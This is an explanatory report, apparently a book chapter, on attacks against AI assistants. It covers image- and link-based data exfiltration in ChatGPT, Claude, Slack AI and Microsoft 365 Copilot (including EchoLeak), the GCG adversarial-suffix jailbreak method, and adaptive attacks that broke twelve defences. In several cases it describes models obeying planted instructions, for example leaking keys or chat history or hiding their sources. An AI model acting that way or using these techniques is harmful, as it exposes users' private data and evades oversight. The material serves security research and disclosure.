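In December 2024 the security company Tenable reported a larger gap in the check, which approved every address on bing.com. Bing's search results are links on that domain that redirect to the listed sites, so Tenable could load its own images through them. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) lists six requests for an update between December and March. Tenable rated the problem medium severity, and OpenAI had still not fixed it when Tenable published.

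Rehberger had also reported several gaps in October 2024. On 1 August 2025, at the start of a month in which he published a flaw nearly every day, he described one of them that OpenAI had left open. The check approved windows.net, a Microsoft domain where any customer of the company's Azure cloud can rent storage and read a log of the requests to it. An attacker could rent storage there, get ChatGPT to load an image from it, and read the stolen data in the log.

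The same weakness could now expose much more, because ChatGPT had begun placing details of the user's recent conversations in the system prompt. A document with planted text could make the model send them out. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger complained that the root cause "keeps coming back to bite ChatGPT" more than two years after the first report. He asked OpenAI several times for the status of the fix in the month before he published, but got no update. He left the exact planted text out of the post, and recommended that OpenAI publish the list of approved domains and let business customers change it.

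Around that time, OpenAI added further protection that stopped the attack, and it explained the design in January 2026. A crawler, a program that collects web pages as a search engine does, records addresses that are already public and has no access to anyone's chats. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if it exactly matches one that the crawler has recorded. An address with Priya's party in it would not match, since nobody had published it before the model wrote it. If an address does not match, ChatGPT tries another site or shows the user a warning first. This does not make a page's content trustworthy, and Spânu and Shadwell claim only that it prevents quiet leaks through the address itself.

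Some data can still leak when every address is public, because the choice of address can reveal information. An attacker with 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit, learns one character per visit. A visit to one of *N* pages reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, which is about 5.2 bits for 36 pages and 12 bits for 4,096, so having over a hundred times as many pages yields little more than twice as much data per visit. This is much less than in the original attack, where a single picture could leak a summary of the whole chat, but a name or a short password can still leak in a dozen visits.

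In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger calls the new check a significant improvement and notes that OpenAI acknowledges the letter-by-letter leak. He suggests refusing to open the same address twice in one session, which would make it harder to spell out words with repeated letters. He also worries that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and would leave it out of new features.

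PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* describes a case in which OpenAI's log viewer for developers lacked this protection. A company had used OpenAI's models to build a tool that checked customers' identities. The tool blocked an answer that contained a malicious picture, but the log viewer displayed the full answer, including the picture, and sent the customer's passport and credit details to the attacker.

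According to The Hacker News (2026), the security firm Permiso reported in May 2026 that ChatGPT still loaded images from pages it had just summarised and displayed those pages' links as if they were its own. Permiso presented this mainly as a phishing risk. An image address copied unchanged from a page contains no chat data, so this problem is less serious than the one from 2023.

### The same flaw in other products

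Vendors kept releasing products with the flaw after it was well known. Amazon fixed the link leak in Q for Business in January 2024. Willison, who keeps a running list of such cases, added GitHub Copilot Chat in June, when GitHub responded to the flaw by blocking images from untrusted domains. In August he added Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, where one doctored employee review in a batch could leak summaries of the others. Microsoft 365 Copilot also had an image leak in 2025.

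Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents users upload, was the clearest case of delay. Rehberger reported the flaw on 4 December 2023, less than two months after Google confirmed the Bard fix. His example in Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* was a customer list in which one customer had put instructions in her own profile. When the user asked about her, NotebookLM sent out another customer's email address. A variant took sales figures from a separate document. Google confirmed the flaw but had not fixed it when Rehberger published, 132 days after his report. The Google team contacted him directly after the post appeared and deployed a fix by 19 April 2024, so publication probably sped up the fix.

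Anthropic had protected Claude by November 2023, but its iPhone app still had the flaw, just as ChatGPT's iPhone app had lagged behind its website. In December 2024 Rehberger announced that Claude's app had been vulnerable until he reported it. That month he also published several flaws in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, including a data leak. He had answered xAI's questions about severity and impact for several weeks, and the company closed every report as "Informational". Willison's account does not include xAI's reasons, and he took the decision as a sign that the company was not taking the problem seriously. In November 2025 another researcher said that Google had marked a report of data leaks through images in Antigravity, its new coding tool, as intended behaviour. But Google's public page for the product listed data exfiltration as a known issue that it was working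 to fix.

The hunters had demonstrated the attacks on their own accounts, invented records or consenting users, so a vendor could reasonably ask whether anyone had lost data this way. The lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety, because an invisible image gives users no reason to complain and the only record of the theft may be in the attacker's log. In December 2025 Willison worried that the industry might not care without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

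### Links that Claude could follow

Claude could leak data without an image, because it has a tool that opens web pages, and opening a page sends its address to a server. Anthropic had anticipated this and let Claude open only the exact addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. An instruction to add the user's answers to an address and open it would therefore fail. Willison tested the tool in September 2025 and was impressed, because the rule did not depend on the model recognising an attack.

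*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how Ayush Paul found the gap. Claude could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website with a page for each letter, each linking to further pages, so that following the links in the right order spelled out a word. Text on the site claimed that AI assistants had to identify their users by browsing to the right profile. The site showed this text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the page would have seen nothing odd. Claude remembers details from a user's past conversations, and in Paul's test it spelled out his name, home city and employer one link at a time.

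Claude opened only addresses it had found on a page, as the rule required, and the order in which it opened them encoded the data. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes a similar leak from ChatGPT. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering the addresses it was given, so the researchers supplied a ready-made address for each character.

Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and did not pay him a bounty. Its developer documentation had already listed links from fetched pages among the addresses the tool could open, and had warned that some risk remained. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping Claude from opening links on the pages it fetches. This makes Claude less useful for browsing, since a user who wants it to read a linked page may have to paste in the address.

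## The adversarial suffix attack and how academic jailbreak research worked

By the summer of 2023, people had been writing jailbreaks by hand for months, but each one took ingenuity, and companies could often block it easily. On 27 July, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a program that produces jailbreaks automatically, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The six researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, Google DeepMind and Bosch's AI centre. Their program finds an adversarial suffix, a short string of mostly meaningless text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when the user adds it to the end.

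### Aiming for an agreeing first line

Companies train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests partly by showing it examples of refusals. Zico Kolter, one of the six researchers, argues that this does not remove the harmful knowledge from the model. In his December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, he said the training had "just kind of plastered over it". The researchers therefore tried to make the model begin its answer with a line such as "Sure, here is how to", followed by the request in the user's own words. A model that starts this way usually goes on to give the harmful answer.

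Suppose *q* is the user's request, *s* is the suffix and *t* is the agreeing first line, which has *h* tokens. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of the whole line is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated from everything before it:

*p*(*t* | *q*, *s*) = *p*(*t*₁ | *q*, *s*) × *p*(*t*₂ | *q*, *s*, *t*₁) × … × *p*(*t*ₕ | *q*, *s*, *t*₁ … *t*ₕ₋₁)

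The program looks for the suffix that makes this probability as high as possible. In practice it minimises a quantity called the loss:

*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*t* | *q*, *s*)

The loss is about 13.8 if the model gives the agreeing line a probability of one in a million, and about 0.7 if the probability is one in two.

The researchers considered two simpler targets for the suffix. One was the full text of a harmful answer, but a request has many possible answers, and the suffix would then suit only one request. The other was the single word "Sure", but a suffix can produce that by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke. Having the model repeat the request in its first line ties its agreement to the harmful task.

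### Searching for the suffix

A program cannot adjust text gradually, as it could adjust the brightness of a picture, because it has to replace one whole token with another. The models in these experiments have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a suffix of 20 tokens allows some 640,000 single swaps, too many to test at every step. The researchers' method, greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, narrows them down:

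1. The program starts with a suffix of filler, such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. It computes the gradient, which estimates how the loss would respond to a small change in the input. For each of the 20 positions it keeps the 256 replacement tokens that look most promising.
3. It picks 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random, runs the model on each and measures the true loss. This test matters because the gradient describes small changes, and swapping a token is a large one.
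4. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and returns to the second step.

After 500 rounds, the program has tested 256,000 versions of the suffix. The search needs the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so it runs only on models whose makers have published them. Kolter called it "about the simplest thing you could possibly do" with gradients. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked almost identically, but at each step it chose one position in advance and tested swaps only there.

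A suffix tuned to one request on one model has limited use. So the researchers added up the losses for 25 harmful requests, and in some runs for several models, and searched for one suffix that lowered the total. The search worked better when they started with one request and added another whenever the suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones.

### Success rates on open and commercial models

To test the method, Zou and colleagues wrote a benchmark called AdvBench. It has 500 harmful strings, which an attack must make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours, which are instructions that the model should refuse. An attack on a behaviour succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to do as asked, and the attack success rate is the percentage of these attacks that succeed.

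The researchers attacked two open models, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. On the first 100 strings, GCG succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna and 57% against Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. They then tuned a suffix on 25 behaviours and tested it on 100 others. GCG and AutoPrompt both succeeded on 98% of these with Vicuna, but on Llama 2, which was harder to attack, GCG succeeded on 84% and AutoPrompt on 35%.

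The researchers then tried suffixes tuned on open models against commercial models, whose weights they could not see. They tested 388 behaviours that they had not used to tune the suffixes. The table gives the percentage that succeeded with the request alone, with one suffix tuned on four open models, and with up to four suffixes tried in turn, counting a success if any of them worked.

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Up to four suffixes |
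|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

These figures describe models from early and mid-2023, which their makers have since replaced. The pattern surprised the researchers, and they could not fully explain it. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it resembled GPT-3.5, and attacks on images also transfer best between models related in this way. That does not explain the results on PaLM 2 and Claude Instant. Kolter thought the most likely cause was that all the models had learned from much the same text, but he called this a hypothesis.

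Claude 2 resisted the attack almost completely. The chat version appeared to have a filter checking requests before the model answered, though the API did not. The researchers got a harmful answer out of Claude 2 by adding some manual work to the suffix, and they doubted that its low score showed lasting robustness. The automated attack was faster than a person across hundreds of requests, but a little manual work could still improve it. One of the researchers took the behaviours on which GPT-3.5 had resisted the suffixes, spent at most 30 seconds rewording each, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

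### Telling the companies and releasing the code

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Metz (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that they told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier in the same week. A few days were enough for the companies to block particular strings, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* mentions preliminary measures. The researchers expected the strings in the paper to stop working, but some still worked when it came out. Willison reported in a short note, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that one worked on ChatGPT.

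Longer notice would have done little to fix the underlying weakness. Kolter told Metz that there was "no obvious solution" and that anyone could create as many of these attacks as they wanted in a short time. Anthropic said it was researching ways to block such attacks, and OpenAI said it was consistently working to make its models more robust. Companies did not pay for jailbreaks, so the researchers also had no reward to wait for.

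They published the method, the benchmark and the code, but held back some of the suffixes. On the project's web page, Zou and colleagues defend the release by arguing that the technique was simple, had appeared in similar forms before, and would have been discovered by any dedicated team. They also judged the added harm to be small for the time being, because handwritten jailbreaks were easy to find. This argument supports publishing the method better than it supports publishing the code, which helps people who could not have written it themselves. But other researchers needed working code to repeat the experiments and test defences.

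The researchers wanted a general result. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* describes a vulnerability in a whole class of models, whereas Rehberger's reports each named a product and a feature. Academic reviewers also expect a new method to beat earlier ones on the same test, and GCG became one of the methods used for comparison. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark for the safety of language models. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) introduces another attack and compares it with GCG and three others, as papers in this field usually do. The search for better algorithms is also becoming automated, and *Claudini* (2026) reports that automated research discovered state-of-the-art attacks.

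Later work found limits to the original attack. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* notes that GCG does well against weakly defended models, but that simple filters easily flag its suffixes because the text is so improbable. *Snare* (2026) tested suffixes tuned on three families of open models against versions of the same models that had been further trained with LoRA, a method that takes little compute. The success rate fell to zero. A suffix that worked on a rival company's chatbot in 2023 could therefore fail on a slightly retrained copy of the model it was tuned on, so the transfer rates in the table are a poor guide to other models.

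### What an attack success rate counts

Success rates make it possible to compare results, which the Bing Chat demonstrations did not. But a success rate depends on several choices, and the suffix paper contains examples of most of them.

The measured success rate depends partly on how many tries the attacker gets. The researchers set GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Claude models to give the same answer every time, and judged that one answer. PaLM 2 gave varying answers, so they collected eight and counted a success if any was harmful. If a model complies with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that complied one time in eight would score about 66% under the eight-answer rule and 12.5% under the one-answer rule. We therefore can't tell from PaLM 2's 66.0% and GPT-4's 46.9% which model was easier to jailbreak.

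AdvBench also counts a reasonable attempt as a success, even if it is incorrect. In his talk, Kolter got ChatGPT to write a tutorial on hot-wiring a car, then admitted he had no idea whether the instructions were right. The benchmark would count the tutorial as a success either way.

Small differences in procedure also affect the result. The paper gives the attack success rate for GPT-3.5 as 86.6% in its table, 87.9% in one passage and up to 84% in another, and the rate for GPT-4 as both 46.9% and 53.6%. These gaps do not change its argument, but they are as large as some improvements that later papers claim.

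Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this problem is common, using jailbreaking as their running example. Drawing on measurement theory from social science, they contend that many published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on comparisons between unlike quantities or on tests that do not measure what they are meant to measure. Under their argument, success rates can still be useful when researchers hold the requests, the number of tries and the judging constant, as Zou and colleagues did when comparing GCG with AutoPrompt.

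### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

A low success rate can also mean that the attack was weak. Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, who had worked on the suffix attack, helped lead the October 2025 study of twelve defences that Willison described. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers had been testing defences against old lists of jailbreaks and injections, or against GCG with a small computing budget and no changes to suit the defence. A real attacker sees the defence first and then designs an attack to beat it. Cryptographers have long assumed this, and researchers who defended image classifiers learned it through a decade of broken defences.

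Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with whichever of four methods seemed most likely to succeed, and sometimes with two. In all four, the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, tries it, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one.

- Gradient search was GCG, largely as its inventors described it. The team used it against only one defence and considered gradient attacks on text still unreliable.
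- In reinforcement learning, a language model wrote attacks over many sessions, and the researchers adjusted its weights to reward the ones that scored well. The model also received the methods section of the defence's own paper.
- The search attack used one language model to rewrite earlier attempts and another to mark them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 tries per test case.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

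Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles tasks such as reading messages and managing a calendar while exposed to text planted to divert it. The jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests similar in purpose to AdvBench.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% each |
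| | RPO | 98% |
| Extra training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters that look for attacks | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate. Fixed attacks could make even an undefended model look more secure than it was. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted all of them but failed in 75% of cases against the search.

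The paper's full figures are less uniform than the main results in the table. With GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, the search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 49% against PIGuard, well below the 75% for the unprotected model. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise these figures, but did not test this. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard barely reduced the agent's usefulness but stopped very few attacks. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of protection because filters block unsophisticated attacks.

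They also warn against comparing the twelve defences with each other, because they tested each one on the benchmark its designers had used or a similar one. One successful attack on a defence is enough for their purpose, which is to show that the original evaluations were misleading. They checked every success by hand because automated judges were easy to fool. In one experiment, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence.

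### People compared with the search program

Contestants typed planted text into a web form, watched the agent respond, and revised their attempt. They did not know whether a defence was active. Whoever found the shortest working text for each challenge won $200, which encouraged people to keep improving their attacks after the first success. Nasr and colleagues told the companies whose models they used about the contest in advance and recorded no personal data.

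The search program succeeded in 69% of the 29 test cases that both it and the contestants attempted, while at least one person succeeded in every case. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each case and the program had a single run. Three contestants tried all 29 cases, and only one of them beat the program, with 75%. The program was therefore about as effective as a determined individual.

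The contest's success rate also depends heavily on how it is defined. At most 2.4% of submissions worked against the MELON defence, whichever model it protected, but somebody eventually won 100% of the cases. A company that receives thousands of attempts a day should care more about the share of cases won, since one working text can be reused against many users.

The share of submissions that succeed also produces some odd results. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked with no defence and 23.8% worked with the PromptGuard filter on. The difference more likely arose because the two challenges drew different contestants, or because people reused what they had learned, than because the filter made the agent easier to hijack. Nasr and colleagues also note that many submissions in an open contest come from beginners, so the average is a poor guide to what an expert could do.

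*Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tests agents against repeated attempts. In its 21 scenarios, a language model attacks an agent over several rounds and changes its approach after each reply, while the agent treats every message as new. The attacker's first message succeeds only 0% to 1% of the time, so a test that stopped there would find hardly anything wrong with the agent.

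Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing these defences is more like computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for a particular target, than like earlier research on image classifiers. They took the paper to a security audience at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Kolter had seen the connection to security in 2023. He conceded that a chatbot explaining how to hot-wire a car was not a big problem, but he worried more about systems that process text from strangers. He compared processing such text to running untrusted code, a comparison Greshake's team had made that February.

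The 2025 tests did not include agents that plan all their actions before they read any untrusted text, a defence that stops text planted in an email from adding a step. Five of the fourteen researchers who ran the tests had also co-written the paper on CaMeL, a system of this kind. The fourteen left CaMeL out because their attacks would have failed by design in most of the chosen cases, and noted that such systems can do fewer tasks. For instance, an agent that has to settle its plan in advance cannot open a message and do whatever a colleague asks in it.

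## Poisoned messages and documents in Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot

In August 2024 PromptArmor reported that an attacker could post a message in a public Slack channel and use it to get data out of a private channel they had never joined. The attack worked through Slack AI, which answers questions by searching a company's messages on the workplace chat service. Victims of the 2023 image attacks had mostly brought the attacker's text into the chat themselves, by pasting it or opening a web page, but Slack AI's search could retrieve an attacker's message that the victim did not know existed.

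Developers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software searches a store of documents for passages that match the user's question and adds the best matches to the model's input. In a company, many people write those passages, and the search can reach everything the user has permission to read. A stranger's message and a confidential file can therefore end up in the same input.

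### A public channel and a private key

In the example in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a developer keeps an API key, a password that programs use to log in to a service, in a private channel with no other members. An attacker with an account in the same workspace creates a public channel, also with no other members, which colleagues would see only if they searched for it. The attacker posts a message there that mentions the key by name and instructs the model to answer questions about it with a fake error message and a link for logging in again. The instructions include adding the key to the link's address, so the attacker does not need to know the key.

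When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both the developer's note and the attacker's message. The search covered every public channel, including those the developer had not joined, and nothing marked the attacker's message as less trustworthy. The model wrote the fake error, and Slack displayed the link. Clicking it would send the key to the attacker's server, and Willison also noted that the leak depended on this click.

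Slack AI lists the messages behind each answer, which might have exposed the attacker, but in this test it cited only the developer's private channel. It did cite the attacker's channel in a second demonstration, where a question about a manager's messages produced a phishing link. PromptArmor concluded that the citations depended largely on chance, so a victim could not rely on them to trace an attack.

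PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August, the same day Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files and connected drives. After that change, an attacker might not need an account if an employee uploaded a PDF that contained hidden instructions. PromptArmor thought this was highly likely to work but had not tested it, because it had finished testing before the change. It told Slack that it would publish soon so that customers could switch the new feature off.

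Slack asked questions for several days and on 19 August judged the evidence insufficient. It replied that the information in the first video came from a public channel, which every member of the workspace can search, and that this was "intended behavior". The attacker's message was in a public channel, but the key was in a private one. The search worked as designed, and the flaw was in what the model and the app did with the results.

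PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, and described the problem as phishing by someone with an existing account under "very limited and specific circumstances". The attack was limited because it required an account and a user's click, but large companies have many account holders, and a link from your own assistant is easy to trust. SC Media asked Slack's owner, Salesforce, about instructions hidden in files and received no answer.

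### Rehberger's chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an employee's mailbox, calendar, Teams chats and stored files. Only people inside the organisation can ask it questions, but anyone can email an employee. Unlike the Slack attacker, someone attacking Copilot therefore does not need an account.

Four days after Slack's patch, Rehberger presented an attack of this kind at the HITCON conference in Taiwan. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an email with planted text that took effect when the user asked Copilot about the email. The text made Copilot search the mailbox without asking the user, so the attacker could reach data unrelated to the user's question, such as a message containing a login code.

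Rehberger used a clickable link to get the data out because Microsoft had closed the image route in Bing Chat after his 2023 report. He hid the stolen text in the link's address, using special characters that computers can read but Copilot did not display. The link looked ordinary to the user, and clicking it sent the contents of the email to Rehberger's server. Copilot had no rule against links to unknown sites and did not remove the invisible characters.

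Microsoft's triage shows how an attack chain can look harmless when the vendor assesses its parts separately. On 17 January 2024 Rehberger reported only the invisible characters, and Microsoft closed the report a day later as low severity. He replied that they would matter more as part of a chain. On 10 February he sent a complete attack that stole sales figures, and Microsoft opened a case within three days. He had planned to present it at a conference in April but held off when Microsoft asked for time until the end of May. By July his demonstrations no longer worked, and Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links. Microsoft did not answer when he asked how it had fixed the flaw, and planted text could still steer Copilot's answers.

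### Bargury's two talks at Black Hat

Michael Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect and co-founder of the security firm Zenity, had already drawn attention to Copilot that month with two talks at Black Hat USA. According to Zenity's *Black Hat USA*, the talk on 7 August, *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot*, covered Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own bots, and showed bots leaking company data despite existing controls. The second talk, *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, took place the next day and covered Microsoft's own assistant, according to Schwartz's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (2024).

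Press coverage of the second talk mixed prompt injection with attacks that start from a compromised account. Fortune (2024) described five ways to manipulate Copilot, one of which turned it into an "automated phishing machine". Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists six demonstrations, and in three of them, including the automated phishing, the attacker already controls an employee's account. In the phishing demonstration, Copilot finds the people the employee works with most and drafts a convincing message to each in the employee's style. This makes an existing break-in worse but does not require prompt injection, because the attacker instructs Copilot as its user.

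The other three attacks start from outside. In Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), Bargury explains that the attacker sends an email, a Teams message or a calendar invitation, and the victim does not have to open it. Copilot could read Teams messages from other organisations even before the victim accepted them. The attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will ask, but Microsoft made this easy by suggesting requests to users, and its top suggestion was to summarise their email.

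One of these attacks leaked data through Copilot's Bing searches, and another sent the user to a phishing site. The third replaced the bank details in an answer about a payment, while Copilot still cited the genuine file as its source. This fraud works without private data leaving the company, so blocking images and links would not prevent it. The citation makes the false answer more convincing, because an employee who glances at the source sees a familiar document.

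Bargury's team identified ten security mechanisms in Copilot, some checking inputs and others outputs, and none stopped the attack. He estimated that if Microsoft blocked his wording, he could find a replacement within hours. This was an expert's guess, but later tests of filters against adaptive attackers support it. He therefore wanted defenders to monitor what Copilot does. He criticised Microsoft for giving customers few ways to do so, but praised its cooperation on the findings. Zenity sells security products for such assistants, so it has a commercial interest in the advice to monitor them.

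### EchoLeak, from the email to the outgoing request

Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, went further in January 2025 with an attack it called EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how one email could make Copilot send out confidential data while an employee used it normally. The team had to get past a separate control at almost every stage.

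The email first had to come up in Copilot's search. Many RAG systems convert each passage of text, and the user's question, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then retrieve the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's. A common measure is the cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

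The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. A short email has one vector, so only questions close to its subject will retrieve it. Aim's team wrote a long email that the software would split into passages. Each passage had a heading on a different office subject, such as induction for new staff or leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics. The team did not know how Copilot's search worked internally, and Ravia does not report how often the email came up. At this stage nothing separated unknown senders' mail from the company's own documents.

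Microsoft had trained a classifier to catch planted instructions, which it calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), before they reached the model. Aim's team worded the email as a request to the employee who received it, without mentioning AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of real attacks to train such filters on. The attacks are also hard to detect because ordinary office emails often ask people to find information and pass it on.

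The model then followed the instructions, which told it to pick out the most sensitive information it had been given and put it in a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it. This is another confused deputy problem, since Copilot had no rule to stop an outsider's email from drawing on internal data. The attack could take anything in the conversation so far, including files Copilot had fetched to answer the employee. Rehberger's chain had gone further by making Copilot search for more.

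Copilot's next control removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only the usual Markdown notation for a link. Links written in another notation survived, and an employee who clicked one would have sent the data to the attacker. Images written in another notation also survived, and they would have sent the data without a click.

The browser's Content Security Policy blocked the image at first because the attacker's server was not an approved source. The policy approved dozens of domains, mostly Microsoft's own, so Aim's team looked for a service on one of them that would fetch any address it received. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service in Teams worked without an invitation.

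The browser therefore requested the picture from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server passed the request on to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The policy controlled only where the browser itself connected. The email also included an instruction never to mention it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out of the sources it listed. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on Aim's account, adds that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

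Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside content strictly separate from internal documents. They suggest, among other things, putting tags around outside content and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. The experiments on role tags give reason to doubt this would be reliable. Reddy and Gujral also say that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. That would stop the attack at retrieval, however the email was worded, but it would make Copilot less useful to people who deal with customers all day.

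### The fix, the score and the claim to be first

Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, said the research took about three months, according to Fortune (2025). Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April but found further problems in May, and Aim waited to publish until Microsoft had dealt with them. Both companies published on 11 June. Gruss complained in TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that the wait of nearly five months was on the "very high side". Somewhat more time had passed between Rehberger's full report and his talk.

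Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and assigned it the identifier CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 9.3 (critical). Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). The lower score is based on the damage being confined to the vulnerable product. The difference could matter to a security team that handles critical flaws first, although Microsoft had already fixed this one.

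No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a real target. Microsoft told Aim that no customers were affected, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that also records no exploitation. Microsoft's statement is better evidence than a lack of reports from victims, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, where the company could look for it. Customers would have found it harder to check.

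Aim's claim to have found the first zero-click attack on AI needs more qualification than it usually received. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* announced "a world first", but Rehberger had already described Bing Chat's 2023 image leak as zero-click, and the leaks from Writer.com and Bard needed no click either. The Bard leak was the closest to EchoLeak because the attacker could share the document uninvited. Victims also did not have to open Bargury's emails, and his attack leaked data through a search.

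Ravia's own wording is narrower. He says that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material, or severely restricted what the attacker could steal, and that EchoLeak did neither. The first limitation applies to the Bing Chat and Writer.com attacks, where the user had opened or named the attacker's page. It applies less well to Bargury's attack, because asking Copilot to summarize one's email is hardly pointing it at a malicious message. EchoLeak required less guessing than Bargury's attack because it covered many subjects at once. It still needed the employee to ask Copilot something, so "zero-click" means only that the employee did nothing beyond ordinary use.

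EchoLeak can fairly be described as the first published attack to combine an unopened email, ordinary questions on many subjects and an automatic leak of whatever was in the conversation, in a widely used product. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He had recently coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the underlying pattern, a system that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. Reddy and Gujral's claim that prompt injection had been largely theoretical until then goes too far, given the earlier reports on Writer.com and Slack AI. Like those earlier attacks, EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers.

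### Copilot after EchoLeak

Microsoft closed the routes that Aim had used, but planted text could still influence the model, and researchers kept finding other ways to get data out. In October 2025 Adam Logue published an attack that used a spreadsheet. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes instructions in white text across several sheets, which Copilot followed when the user asked for a summary. Copilot had gained a feature for displaying diagrams written in a text notation called Mermaid, and the attack sent the data out through a link in one of these diagrams.

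Microsoft's public records make it hard to judge how often this happened. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw from the same month, also scored at 9.3. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records one from 2026 that required no action from customers. Microsoft gave both the same title as EchoLeak, so outsiders cannot tell from the titles whether an old fix had failed or an attacker had found a new route.

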